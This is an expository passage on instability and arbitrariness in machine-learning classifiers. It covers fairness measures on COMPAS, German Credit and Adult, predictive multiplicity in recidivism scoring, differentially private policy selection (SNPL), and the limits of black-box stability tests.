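More data would not eliminate disagreement between models either, because the training sample is only one source of uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used 594 combinations of modelling choices, measurement definitions and source hospital, and trained models on 100 random samples for each combination. They then applied all the models to the same 100 patients, with a risk threshold of 10% for recommending surgery. When only the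 training sample varied, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 patients reduced the average share of models that disagreed with the majority decision for a patient from 6% to 1%. When everything varied, the share fell only from 12% to 11%. The models still separated malignant from benign tumours very well on average, with a c-statistic of 0.92 to 0.93.

The argument from average benefit is convincing when a health service is deciding whether to adopt a treatment rule, provided that the rule clearly beats treating everybody or nobody. It does not justify telling a patient that the risk of death is 24% when an equally good model might have predicted 8% or 58%. Barreñada and colleagues accept this, and conclude that predictions should inform care rather than dictate it. A good average also does not justify instability that developers could easily avoid. If two models bring the same benefit,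 Riley and colleagues would choose the more stable one, as would Miller and Blume.

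## Recidivism and credit classifiers: instability and fairness

Two small datasets have shaped much of the research on fair classification. COMPAS covers several thousand defendants in Florida and records whether police arrested each one again within two years. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants and labels each a good or bad risk. Researchers train a classifier on such data and check whether it treats groups, such as men and women, alike. A classifier can pass this check even though retraining it would reverse many of its decisions about individuals, and the result of the check can also change with retraining.

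### Group fairness and how much its scores vary

Let ŷ = 1 if the classifier predicts the outcome, y = 1 if the outcome really occurs, and g = 0 or 1 depending on the person's group. Demographic parity requires that both groups get the prediction equally often. Its gap is

|P(ŷ = 1 | g = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | g = 1)|.

Equal opportunity considers only people for whom the outcome occurs, such as applicants who would repay a loan. Its gap is

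|P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, g = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, g = 1)|.

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. In recidivism prediction, the false positive rate is the share of the people who would not reoffend whom the classifier flags. Equalised odds can conflict with demographic parity. If 30% of one group and 50% of the other reoffend, a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds but has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points.

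Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, measured how much fairness and accuracy scores depend on how the data are randomly split. They used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, they ran 100 random splits for several methods meant to make classifiers fairer. The equal opportunity gap varied more between splits than accuracy did.

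Group sizes help explain this. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants are young people who would repay. If a different split leads the models to refuse five more of them, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but the true positive rate for young applicants falls by five points.

Barrainkua and colleagues then used 10,000 splits to estimate how often each outcome occurs when two fairness methods are compared. In one comparison, one method was more accurate and the other fairer in 80% of splits, but the second method was better overall in 15%. In another, the usual winner won in 83% of splits. A researcher who runs a single cross-validation would therefore get an unusual result about once in every five or six attempts. Barrainkua and colleagues propose treating each group's counts of right and wrong decisions as uncertain and reporting a probability for every possible outcome.

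Such variation also makes a fairness test easy to game. Zhang and Chu cite a study in which design and evaluation choices gave one model very different fairness scores. Suppose the true gap is 6 points, the measured gap varies around it with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the limit is 2 points. About one run in seven would pass, and a developer who tries 20 runs would have roughly a 95% chance of at least one pass. If the variation comes from the test data rather than the models, the model that passed is no fairer than the others.

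### When another person's record changes the decision

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, asked how often a person's outcome depends on whether one other person was in the training data. Their example is an applicant in reasonable financial health whose car loan depends on whether a stranger once applied to the same bank. For an algorithm A, a training set S and a person x, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

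LUF(A, S, x) = max over i and k of |P[A(S)(x) = k] − P[A(S∖i)(x) = k]|,

where S∖i is the training set without record i, k is a possible prediction, and the probability covers the randomness in training. If training is deterministic, the value is 1 when some single removal changes the person's prediction and 0 otherwise. Its average over people is then the share of the population whose prediction depends on at least one other record.

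Uniform stability bounds the change in loss for every possible training set, whereas this measure concerns predictions from the training set in use. This measure is also stricter than a common form of leave-one-out stability, which averages the change in loss on the removed record. Removing a record can leave the loss on that record unchanged and still reverse the algorithm's predictions for other people.

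Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any training result, also limits leave-one-out unfairness. With the usual privacy parameters ε and δ, the bound is e^ε − 1 + δ. For ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, this is about 0.105, but above ε = 0.69 the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Leave-one-out unfairness, like uniform stability averaged over seeds, is zero for an algorithm that decides by coin toss alone.

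Black and Fredrikson fixed the random seed, switched off non-deterministic hardware operations and trained a neural network on each of several datasets. They then removed 100 training records, one at a time, and retrained after each removal. About 7% of people in German Credit received a different prediction after at least one removal, as did about 10% in Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They never removed most of the records, so the full rates could be higher. Each removal changed the prediction for at least one other person.

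Removing one person from the training data of a model trained on the Adult dataset, a 39-year-old service worker who had left school after 11th grade, changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. The original model had predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000, and the retrained model predicted that she did not.

The highest rate was about 77%, for a network that judges whether two photographs show the same face. That experiment used 50 removals. Its result is harder to interpret because the training procedure generated pairs of faces as it ran, which added some randomness of its own.

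Accuracy and overfitting were poor guides to these rates. The German Credit network was 25 percentage points less accurate on new cases than on its training data, compared with about 3 points for the Adult network, yet fewer of its predictions flipped. Linear models' predictions flipped far less often on most datasets, and nearly all the flips affected people close to the threshold. Linear models were also almost as accurate as the networks, at 74.5% against 75.0% on German Credit and 84.0% against 84.2% on Adult, so a developer could have avoided most of the instability on these two datasets with very little loss of accuracy.

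Adversarial training roughly doubled the share of affected people on most datasets, and on Adult one version raised it to about 25%. Randomised smoothing, which protects a trained model against input changes by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input, made little difference. Whether input robustness conflicts with algorithmic stability therefore depends on the method.

The rates for neural networks probably overstate the influence of the removed person. These networks learn from small batches of records, and removing one record can change how the others are grouped, so part of the effect may come from this reshuffling. Black and Fredrikson also retrained with 100 different seeds and found effects similar in size to those of removing a record, though larger on German Credit and smaller on Adult. The distinction hardly matters to the applicant, but it affects the choice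 of remedy, since averaging over seeds could reduce the effect of reshuffling.

### Self-consistency and the ensemble that abstains

Cooper and colleagues resampled the whole training set instead of removing single records. They measured self-consistency, the probability that two refits give the same decision for a person, which equals one minus the decision flip rate. Self-consistency ranges from about 0.5, when the refits split evenly between two decisions, to 1, when they all give the same decision. At 0.7, roughly 82% of refits give one decision and 18% give the other.

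With 101 random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5, which means their classifications were little better than a coin toss. On average, the same forests showed fairly small differences in error rates between racial groups, so a group fairness test would have missed this instability.

Arbitrariness can also differ between groups. In an older version of Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but men's predictions were less consistent than women's. Cooper and colleagues measured the difference as the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions of self-consistency. The area was 0.127 by sex in Adult and 0.007 by race in COMPAS.

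Their remedy is a bagged ensemble that can abstain. It combines 101 models and returns the majority prediction only if self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum, such as 0.75, which requires about 85% of the models to agree. Otherwise it leaves the case to some other process. On COMPAS with random forests, this simple ensemble would abstain for almost half of the people. A "super" ensemble abstains less often because each of its 101 members is itself a bagged model and so varies less.

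On the Adult dataset, single random forests were wrong about 17% of the time. The simple ensemble was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided, and the super ensemble in 14%. The error rate would have been close to 40% for the people on whom the simple ensemble abstained, so most of the predictions it withheld would have been of little value.

Cooper and colleagues report that almost all the benchmarks they tested were close to fair once they accounted for variance, even without methods designed to improve fairness. Three of their results show how the gaps between groups changed, in percentage points. The HMDA data are 244,107 mortgage applications from New York in 2017.

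| Data and measure | Average over single models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positive rate by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult, false negative rate by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| HMDA, false negative rate by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The ensembles did not consistently narrow the gap in error rates between groups. On HMDA, the super ensemble reduced errors for both groups, but more for non-Hispanic applicants, so the gap widened. On COMPAS, the average gap across single models was already small, and the changes were within the variation between test splits. Individual models had very different error rates for the same group, so a researcher who trains only a few may find a large gap. The ensembles largely eliminated these large gaps.

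This is a strong objection to fairness studies that rely on a few models, but it does not show that every system is unbiased. The classifiers were new models trained on the COMPAS data, so the result is not direct evidence about the commercial risk scores that American courts have used. The ensembles' error rates also exclude the cases on which they abstained. If a biased official decides those cases, the whole process can be unfair even if the classifier's own decisions are fair.

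### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with similar accuracy give the same person different predictions. Researchers often study it through the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is at most ε above that of the best model or of a chosen reference model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the set's ambiguity as the share of new cases on which its models do not all agree.

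The result depends on ε and on how researchers search for models, since they can rarely list them all. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends training many models on resampled data and with different settings or seeds, then keeping the accurate ones. Varying only the data or only the settings would miss some of the disagreement.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Staff consider its risk level when they prepare decisions on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of 17,542 releases and searched for simple scoring rules with whole-number weights in which progress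 in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. They ended up with 78 rules of similar accuracy and fairness.

Two rules drawn at random from the 78 agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Similar accuracy alone does not guarantee such high agreement. Under Singh and Castillo's formula, two random rules could agree as little as about 54% of the time if each rule were wrong about 35% of people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible across people. These 78 rules mostly misjudged the same people and disagreed mainly about people near the threshold.

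This result is more encouraging than the COMPAS one, but the two studies varied different things. Cooper and colleagues resampled the training data, while Singh and Castillo kept the data fixed and varied the search's seed and error tolerance. Their 78 rules also had to meet the conditions on rehabilitation and fairness, which narrowed the choice. Rules refit on resampled releases might agree less.

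Different rules can produce the same decision for different reasons. The weights of the 78 rules differed considerably, so the explanation a prisoner receives for a high score may depend on which rule the prison adopts.

To settle disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the rules assigns. They base this on the legal principle of ruling in the defendant's favour when in doubt. They tested the resulting policy on people released in 2019, comparing it with typical rules trained for accuracy alone and with the current system.

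| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi model | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| Rules trained for accuracy alone (average) | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest score among the 78 rules | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

The lowest-score policy had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy among people who reoffended and the accuracy among those who did not) than a majority vote or a random choice among the rules. Some of this advantage probably comes from the training data. For recent years, researchers could identify people who had already reoffended but could not yet classify the rest as non-recidivists, so they left the rest out. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were recidivists, compared with 29% in the test year, and rules trained on such data tend to overestimate risk. Raising the threshold of a single rule might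 have corrected much of that error too.

### Classifiers designed to be both stable and fair

Methods that enforce group fairness can be unstable themselves. Huang and Vishnoi (2019), in *Stable and Fair Classification*, cite an earlier comparison on Adult in which the fairness score of one such method had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points over ten random splits. They address this by adding the regularisation term from the theory of uniform stability to a fair classifier's training objective. The algorithm picks the score function f that minimises

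(1/N) · Σᵢ L(f, sᵢ) + λ‖f‖², subject to Ω(f) ≤ 0.

Here N is the number of training examples sᵢ, L is the loss, and Ω is a convex function that stands in for a fairness requirement. Huang and Vishnoi prove that replacing one example changes the loss on any case by at most

σ²κ² / (λN),

where σ and κ have the same meaning as in Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound. That bound gives the same limit for a replacement, so the fairness constraint does not weaken the guarantee.

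The cost in accuracy also has a bound. If the best fair classifier f* has norm at most B, the expected loss exceeds that of f* by at most

σ²κ² / (λN) + λB².

A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the second. With σ = κ = B = 1 and N = 10,000, the best choice is λ = 0.01. Replacing one training example can then change the loss by at most 0.01, and the expected excess loss is at most 0.02.

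The proof assumes that Ω stays the same when a training example changes. But developers often calculate the fairness constraint from the training data, so replacing a record also changes the constraint slightly, an effect the theorem does not cover.

Huang and Vishnoi tested the idea on three existing methods, using 50 random training sets from the Adult dataset. For the method with the unstable fairness score, two refits gave different predictions for an average of about 70 of the roughly 9,000 people in the test set when λ was 0, and about 25 when λ was 0.02. The standard deviation of its fairness score fell from 4.1 to about 1 percentage point. Across all three methods, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points.

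Adding a stability term did not make every classifier fairer. Huang and Vishnoi measured demographic parity as the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. As λ rose from 0 to 0.05, the ratio by race improved from 0.58 to 0.76 for one method but fell from 0.57 to 0.30 for another, even though the second method became more stable. Anyone who adds a stability term therefore has to measure fairness again afterwards.

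*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that group fairness constraints can make individual predictions more arbitrary. This can be true even if Singh and Castillo's extra requirements increased agreement, as they suggest. A fairness requirement excludes some models, but if it also forces developers to accept lower accuracy, many other models become acceptable.

Noise in the data affects fairness methods differently. Small, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is your Fair Model?*, added increasing amounts of random noise to five datasets. Threshold optimisation, which adjusts a trained model's decisions separately for each group, was often the fairest method at low noise levels and the least fair at high ones. Two methods that act before or during training became fairer as the noise grew, but this is a limited achievement because a classifier that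 can no longer distinguish between people will treat groups alike.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define group fairness itself as a kind of stability. They keep a trained classifier fixed and change the share π of the population that belongs to one group. If the classifier gives a positive prediction to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, its overall positive rate is

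0.8 · (1 − π) + 0.4π = 0.8 − 0.4π.

The slope's magnitude equals the demographic parity gap, 0.4, so demographic parity holds exactly when the overall rate does not depend on the mix of groups. Likewise, equal opportunity holds exactly when the true positive rate does not depend on the mix of groups among people with y = 1.

This matters when an organisation trains a classifier in one place and uses it in another. Taturyan and colleagues combine models trained on differently weighted populations and require the overall rate to stay near a chosen target for a range of values of π. When they trained a classifier on census data from California and applied it to 11 other states, it stayed closer to the target than the alternatives did, but not exactly on it, because the states differ in more than their mix of groups. On the Adult dataset, with demographic parity as the requirement, the method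 lost more accuracy than the alternatives did.

Their definition does not cover refits. A classifier can have the same positive rate in every population and still reverse its decision for half of the applicants when it is next refit, so the classifier needs a separate test for individual arbitrariness.

### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anybody?

Suppose a lender's classifier has equal error rates for every group, but half of its refits would approve an applicant whom the deployed model refuses. Black and Fredrikson argue that such a decision can be unfair regardless of how the lender treats anyone else, because no consistent and intelligible criterion justifies it. They point out that European data protection law entitles applicants to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If a refusal depends on whether the training data included a particular stranger, knowing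 this gives the applicant nothing to act on.

The opposing view is that a lender has to set a cutoff somewhere, and that the evidence doesn't strongly support either decision for people close to it. Consistency can also concentrate errors on the same people. One classifier might misjudge the same 20% of applicants after every refit, while another misjudges each applicant in 20% of refits. The second is less consistent but spreads the errors more evenly, and someone who did not know which applicant they would be might well prefer it.

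Arbitrariness is most objectionable when the developer could have avoided it. The original model's prediction for the woman in the Adult data was confident, and a linear model of almost the same accuracy rarely reverses such predictions. But when the evidence about a person really is balanced, a more stable algorithm would only make the same debatable choice every time.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is usually not a special moral concern on its own. They object to arbitrariness when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, because it can then shut a person out of a range of opportunities. Suppose ten lenders would each approve an applicant in half of the cases where they retrain their model. The applicant has a 50% chance of being refused by all ten if they share one model,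 but a 1 in 1,024 chance if they train their models independently.

That calculation also implies that with ten independent lenders, almost every borderline applicant eventually gets a loan, including those who will default, so varied models loosen the standard across the market. This may be desirable, but lenders could also achieve it by lowering their thresholds. Separate models may also not be independent if the lenders buy their data from the same credit agency. In criminal justice there is usually only one decision-maker, and a defendant cannot apply to another court for a different risk score.

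Lotteries are one response to instability. If a lender can make 20 more loans and has 60 applicants it cannot meaningfully rank, an open lottery gives each a one-in-three chance. A trained model also picks 20 of them partly by chance, but its scores obscure this, and the applicants it rejects will be rejected again each time they reapply until the lender retrains it. Lotteries suit scarce goods to which people have roughly equal claims. They are harder to defend for prison, where no fixed number of people has to be detained. Singh and Castillo also cite evidence that the people affected often dislike random decisions.

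Abstention avoids giving predictions with unwarranted confidence, but someone still has to decide those cases. A court that used the simple ensemble on COMPAS would have to decide almost half of all cases without a prediction, and its officials might be no more consistent than the refitted models. Cooper and colleagues accept that the algorithm may abstain more often for one group, as it did for men in Adult, and consider this arguably better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions.

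Resolving doubt in the person's favour, as Singh and Castillo propose, suits punishment, where overestimating risk harms the individual. However, it also gives low scores to more people who will reoffend. In lending, the same policy would approve anyone whom at least one acceptable model approves. That protects applicants from arbitrary refusal, but the lender would lose more money, and some borrowers would take on debts they cannot repay.

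## Choosing a text-message policy from one noisy experiment

A technology company can send text messages to bring people back to its service, but each message costs money and many recipients would have come back anyway. The company therefore wants a policy that decides who gets a message. The policy should improve a goal outcome, here retention (whether people keep using the service), without worsening a guardrail outcome, here the cost of the messages, by more than a set amount. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, study how to pick such a policy from thousands of candidates with a single randomised experiment, when the effects are small compared with the noise.

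A randomised experiment lets the company estimate the results of policies it has never used. Suppose a random half of users got messages. To estimate retention under a policy that messages only new users, an analyst takes the new users who got messages and the older users who did not. The analyst counts each one twice, to stand in for similar users who were randomly assigned the other way. This is a simple form of off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. For a single policy chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average.

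### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the company compares 100 policies with its current one, and each estimated change in retention has a standard error of 1 percentage point. Assume for simplicity that the errors are independent. If none of the policies has any effect, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 points on average. A one-sided test at the 5% level accepts any estimate above 1.64 points, so there is a 99.4% chance that at least one policy passes. The estimate for a policy chosen in advance is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest estimate tends to be too high because it was selected partly for its error. Real policies message some of the same people, which makes their errors correlated and the exaggeration smaller.

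The company can remove the exaggeration by splitting the data. It picks a winner on one half and evaluates it once on the other half, whose errors had no influence on the choice. But this makes real improvements harder to find. Suppose one of the 100 policies adds 3 points and the other 99 add nothing. With half the data, the standard error is 1.41 points, and the luckiest of the 99 appears to add about 3.5 points. The good policy wins only 36% of the time. When it wins, it passes the test on the second half 68% of the time, whereas it would pass a test on all the data 91% of the time. Overall, the company finds the good policy about 25% of the time.

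The Bonferroni correction uses all the data for both purposes but divides the permitted error rate by the number of policies. With 100 policies, an estimate has to exceed 3.29 points, and the good policy's estimate does so 39% of the time. Each additional policy raises the threshold, even if it has no chance of being chosen.

Splitting also fails if the company uses the second half more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 test records and 10,000 variables, all random noise. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. Because the analyst had used the test set to choose the variables, it was no longer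 an independent check.

### Choices that barely depend on any one record

A selection exaggerates the winner's performance when it follows the noise in one particular dataset. If replacing any single record would hardly change the selection, it cannot follow that noise closely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their measure of stability is differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect the people in a dataset. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

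P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O)

for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible outputs. The probability covers only the algorithm's own random numbers. With ε = 0.01, replacing one person's record can raise a policy's chance of selection from 20% to at most 20.2%.

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that the algorithm has to be random. Without randomness, each policy's chance of selection is either 0 or 1. As with Kutin and Niyogi's yes-or-no loss, only an algorithm that makes the same choice for every dataset could then satisfy the definition.

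Older definitions, such as uniform stability, are not enough here, because an analyst who uses the output of one stable algorithm to decide what to run next can end up with an unstable sequence. Differential privacy avoids this problem. Further calculations on the output alone do not increase ε, and the total ε over successive steps is at most the sum of their individual values.

A dataset can be misleading about a policy, for example because the policy's estimate is too high by more than some margin. Suppose that for every policy fixed in advance, the probability of this is at most β. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a selection from n records is differentially private with ε ≤ √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), the dataset is misleading about the selected policy with probability at most 3√β, regardless of the number of candidates. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.0001, any ε up to 0.021 gives a probability of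 at most 3%.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For a dataset S and a selected policy y,

P(S | y) / P(S) = P(y | S) / P(y).

The left side is the factor by which learning the winner changes the probability of S. If this factor is close to 1, the winner reveals little about the noise in the data, and evaluating it is almost like evaluating a policy fixed in advance. On the right side, changing one record changes P(y | S) by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing all n records could change it by a factor of e^(nε), but the records are independent and their effects mostly cancel, so the typical factor is about e^(ε√n). With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the typical factor is about 1.1, compared with a worst case of 22,000. McDiarmid's inequality makes this precise, and Bousquet and Elisseeff's guarantee uses the same inequality.

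Bassily and colleagues improved the result for an analyst who asks a long series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. To estimate 10,000 averages to within 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the analyst needs 4 million records with plain sample averages, about 180,000 under the 2014 analysis of a method that adds noise to each answer, and 40,000 under Bassily and colleagues' analysis. Only the ratios between these figures are meaningful.

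The theory also provides a way to use the same test set repeatedly. The method of Dwork and colleagues compares a score on the training data with the score on the test data. If the two agree to within a slightly random margin, the analyst sees only the training score; otherwise, the analyst sees the test score with some noise added. In the experiment with pure noise, the method prevented the false 63% score. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

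### How SNPL picks a policy

SNPL stands for "safe noisy policy learning". The user sets an error level α, a baseline policy π₀ and a weight w_j of zero or less for each guardrail outcome j. Let V_j(π) be the average of outcome j under policy π. With probability at least 1 − α, the selected policy π̂ must satisfy

V_j(π̂) ≥ (1 + w_j) · V_j(π₀) for every guardrail j.

A weight of 0 permits no deterioration, and a weight of −0.1 permits a loss of 10%. For a cost, the inequality reverses. The company can also list the goal as a guardrail with weight 0, which requires that retention not fall.

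The procedure has six steps.

1. Set ε = γ/√n for a small constant γ, and replace α with a stricter level α′.
2. Draw a random threshold centred on zero.
3. Take the candidates in turn. For each one, calculate a lower confidence bound on its margin over every guardrail, take the smallest bound as its score, and add fresh random noise. Put the policy on a shortlist if the result exceeds the threshold.
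4. Stop when the shortlist contains η policies or no candidates are left.
5. Recalculate the bounds for the shortlisted policies at level α′, without noise, and discard any policy that has a bound of zero or less.
6. Return the remaining policy with the highest estimated goal outcome, or the baseline if none remains.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose scale is its average distance from zero. The scale is 2Bη/ε for the threshold and 4Bη/ε for the scores, where B limits how much one record can change a score. This noise makes the shortlist ε-differentially private. Steps 5 and 6 can then use the same records again, at the price of the stricter level

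α′ = (α − δ) · exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/δ)/2)).

Here δ can be any number between 0 and α, and the best choice makes α′ largest. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, α′ is about 0.081, so reusing the data requires only a slightly lower level. With γ = 0.5, α′ falls to 0.035. Because ε values add up, five successive selections from the same experiment with γ = 0.1 each also give α′ = 0.035.

This helps because the bounds have to hold only for the shortlist. The text-message test had 2,949 candidates and two guardrails, so the Bonferroni correction had to cover 5,898 bounds at once, while SNPL with η = 10 had to cover 20.

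Cho and colleagues provide two versions. The finite-sample version is valid for any number of records, but conservative. In the text-message test, its bounds were at least 3.4 standard errors below the estimates, compared with 4.8 for the Bonferroni correction. The asymptotic version gives narrower bounds, but they are guaranteed only in the limit of large samples and can fail in small ones. It relies on a normal approximation, allows for correlations between policies, and reduces noise by predicting each person's outcome with a regression. Both versions protect averages over the population that supplied the data, so a policy could pass and still make things worse for a particular group of users.

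### The text-message results

The company's experiment had about 1.2 million observations. Building the candidate policies used most of them, leaving about 13,000 for choosing between the candidates. Some candidates were hard to judge, with an estimated margin over a guardrail of only 0.008 standard errors. Cho and colleagues required that retention not fall and that cost rise by no more than 50%, with α = 0.1. They drew 300 samples of each size they tested from the 13,000 records, and compared SNPL with the Bonferroni correction and with data splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the records for selection.

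With 12,000 records, the finite-sample version of SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Its average gain in retention was 2.5 times that of the best alternative. The asymptotic version had its clearest advantage at 1,000 records, where it found a new policy about 30 percentage points more often than the best alternative. At 4,000 records, the Bonferroni correction achieved a larger gain in retention because it could choose among all the candidates.

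SNPL never returned a policy that broke a guardrail. Data splitting with asymptotic bounds did so at small sample sizes, in up to 44% of the cases where it returned a new policy. Splitting can also miss good policies. In one run with 500 records, the estimates differed so much between the two halves that a policy that looked safe on the first half failed on the second.

However, the published settings imply that the data had almost no influence on SNPL's shortlist of ten candidates, which was close to a random draw. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and each treatment had a probability of 1/2, so B is at least 8/n. With η = 10 and γ = 0.1, the noise added to each score has a scale of at least 3,200/√n, or 29 for 12,000 records. The true margins that the scores estimate cannot exceed 1. A policy whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is at most 0.4% more likely to pass the threshold.

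This does not undermine the guarantee, since no selection is more stable than a random draw. But it suggests that SNPL did well mainly because it had only ten policies to test and the company had already built good candidates from over a million other records. Using those records to pick ten candidates in advance might have worked about as well.

Results on synthetic data fit this explanation. The candidates in those tests were simple threshold rules, the effects were much stronger relative to the noise, and each sample had 1,000 records. The table shows how often each method returned a new policy. None of these policies broke a guardrail.

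| Candidates | Data split, 25% for selection | Bonferroni | SNPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 51% | 54% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 54% | 23% |
| 500 | 47% | 63% | 19% |

Cho and colleagues recommend SNPL only for weak signals and large sets of candidates, and plan to look for better settings.

A differentially private selection is also not necessarily repeatable. Two analysts who run SNPL on the same records with different random seeds may well get policies that message different people. A pure lottery satisfies differential privacy perfectly, with ε = 0, just as it satisfies uniform stability averaged over seeds. Differential privacy makes the evaluation of the chosen policy trustworthy, but if the company also wants consistent decisions, it has to measure consistency separately.

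### Can an outsider test for stability?

SNPL's guarantee comes from a proof about noise of a known size. Without such a proof, a company that wants to test a supplier's algorithm can only retrain it and compare the results, which has the strict limits that Luo and Barber proved. Those limits build on an earlier result by Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*. Let f_n be the model that the algorithm learns from n records, and f_(n−1) the model it learns with the same random seed after one record is removed. They call the algorithm stable if

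P(|f_n(X) − f_(n−1)(X)| > t) ≤ q,

where X is a new case, t is a tolerance and q is a small probability. Unlike uniform stability, this definition allows a few bad training sets.

A black-box test can run the algorithm on any datasets, including resampled and simulated ones, but cannot inspect its code. The test is valid if it certifies any unstable algorithm with probability at most α, whatever the source of the data. One valid test divides the records into separate groups of n, trains with and without one record in each group, and counts how often the prediction for a new case changes by more than t. If q and α are both 5%, 59 groups without such a change are enough to certify the algorithm. An algorithm whose predictions change by more than t over 5% of the time would pass all 59 groups with probability below 0.95^59, or about 4.8%.

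This test looks wasteful, since it needs 59 times as many records as the algorithm trains on. Yet Kim and Barber prove that no valid test can do substantially better. With N labelled records of real-valued outcomes, the chance of certifying a stable algorithm is at most

α · ((1 − q*)/(1 − q))^(N/n),

where q* is the true probability of a large change. A company with 1.2 million records could certify a perfectly stable algorithm that trains on about 20,000 of them. If the algorithm trains on all the available records, N/n is 1, which gives Luo and Barber's figure of 5.3%. An imperfect algorithm is harder to certify. If q* is 2%, a test needs at least 96 times as many records as the algorithm trains on before it can be sure of succeeding.

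The proof relies on an algorithm with a hidden flaw. Suppose a tester has n records, and the test certifies a perfectly stable algorithm A with probability p. Because outcomes are real-valued, there is always some value y* that is not in the data and that the test never tries. Let A′ be identical to A, except that it makes absurd predictions when it trains on exactly n records that include y*. Now suppose the source of the data changes so that slightly more than 5% of datasets of size n contain y*. A′ is unstable, because removing any record from such a dataset turns absurd predictions into normal ones. But almost 95% of the time, the tester's records do not contain y*, and every run of A′ gives the same result as a run of A. The test therefore certifies A′ with probability about 0.95p. A valid test must keep this to 5% or less, so p is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

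More refits do not help, because the resampled and simulated datasets do not contain y* either. Knowing that the algorithm only produces simple models, such as linear ones, barely helps, since the flaw is in how the algorithm picks a model. The tester also cannot avoid the limit by estimating an upper bound for q instead of asking for a yes-or-no verdict. Kim and Barber show that a valid method for one task would yield a valid method for the other.

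If outcomes and variables have only a few possible values, a tester could in principle try them all. Luo and Barber therefore extended the result to finite sets of values and limited computation, measured as the total number of records the tester feeds into the algorithm over all training runs. Suppose the company has 12,000 records with a yes-or-no outcome and 30 yes-or-no variables, which allow more than a billion combinations. Even if the tester trains the algorithm 10,000 times on 12,000 records each time, the chance of certifying a perfectly stable algorithm is at most about 6%. With ten variables there are only 1,024 combinations, and the limit on data no longer rules out a useful test.

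Even with unlimited data, testing stability would still require computation. A randomised algorithm may be unstable for only a small share of its random seeds, and a test that never tries those seeds cannot detect the instability. With q and α at 5%, a tester needs at least 59 full-sized training runs to be sure of certifying even a perfectly stable algorithm.

### What remains possible

Developers can still make an algorithm stable by design. Nearest-neighbour rules and ridge regression have been proved stable, and adding noise can make selections such as SNPL's stable too. Bagging on subsets of the records can stabilise even an algorithm that nobody understands, although each model then learns from less data and may predict less well. An auditor who can read the code has an easier task than a black-box tester. For SNPL, the auditor would check the value of B, the amount of noise, and whether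 anybody had already used the 13,000 records to narrow down the candidates.

Luo and Barber suggest studying cases in which part of the algorithm is known, such as a simple regression on variables that a complex model has produced. Kim and Barber suggest testing a weaker property, stability on the particular dataset at hand. A tester with plenty of data can also certify that the algorithm is stable on much smaller training sets, but must then assume that it remains stable when it trains on more data.

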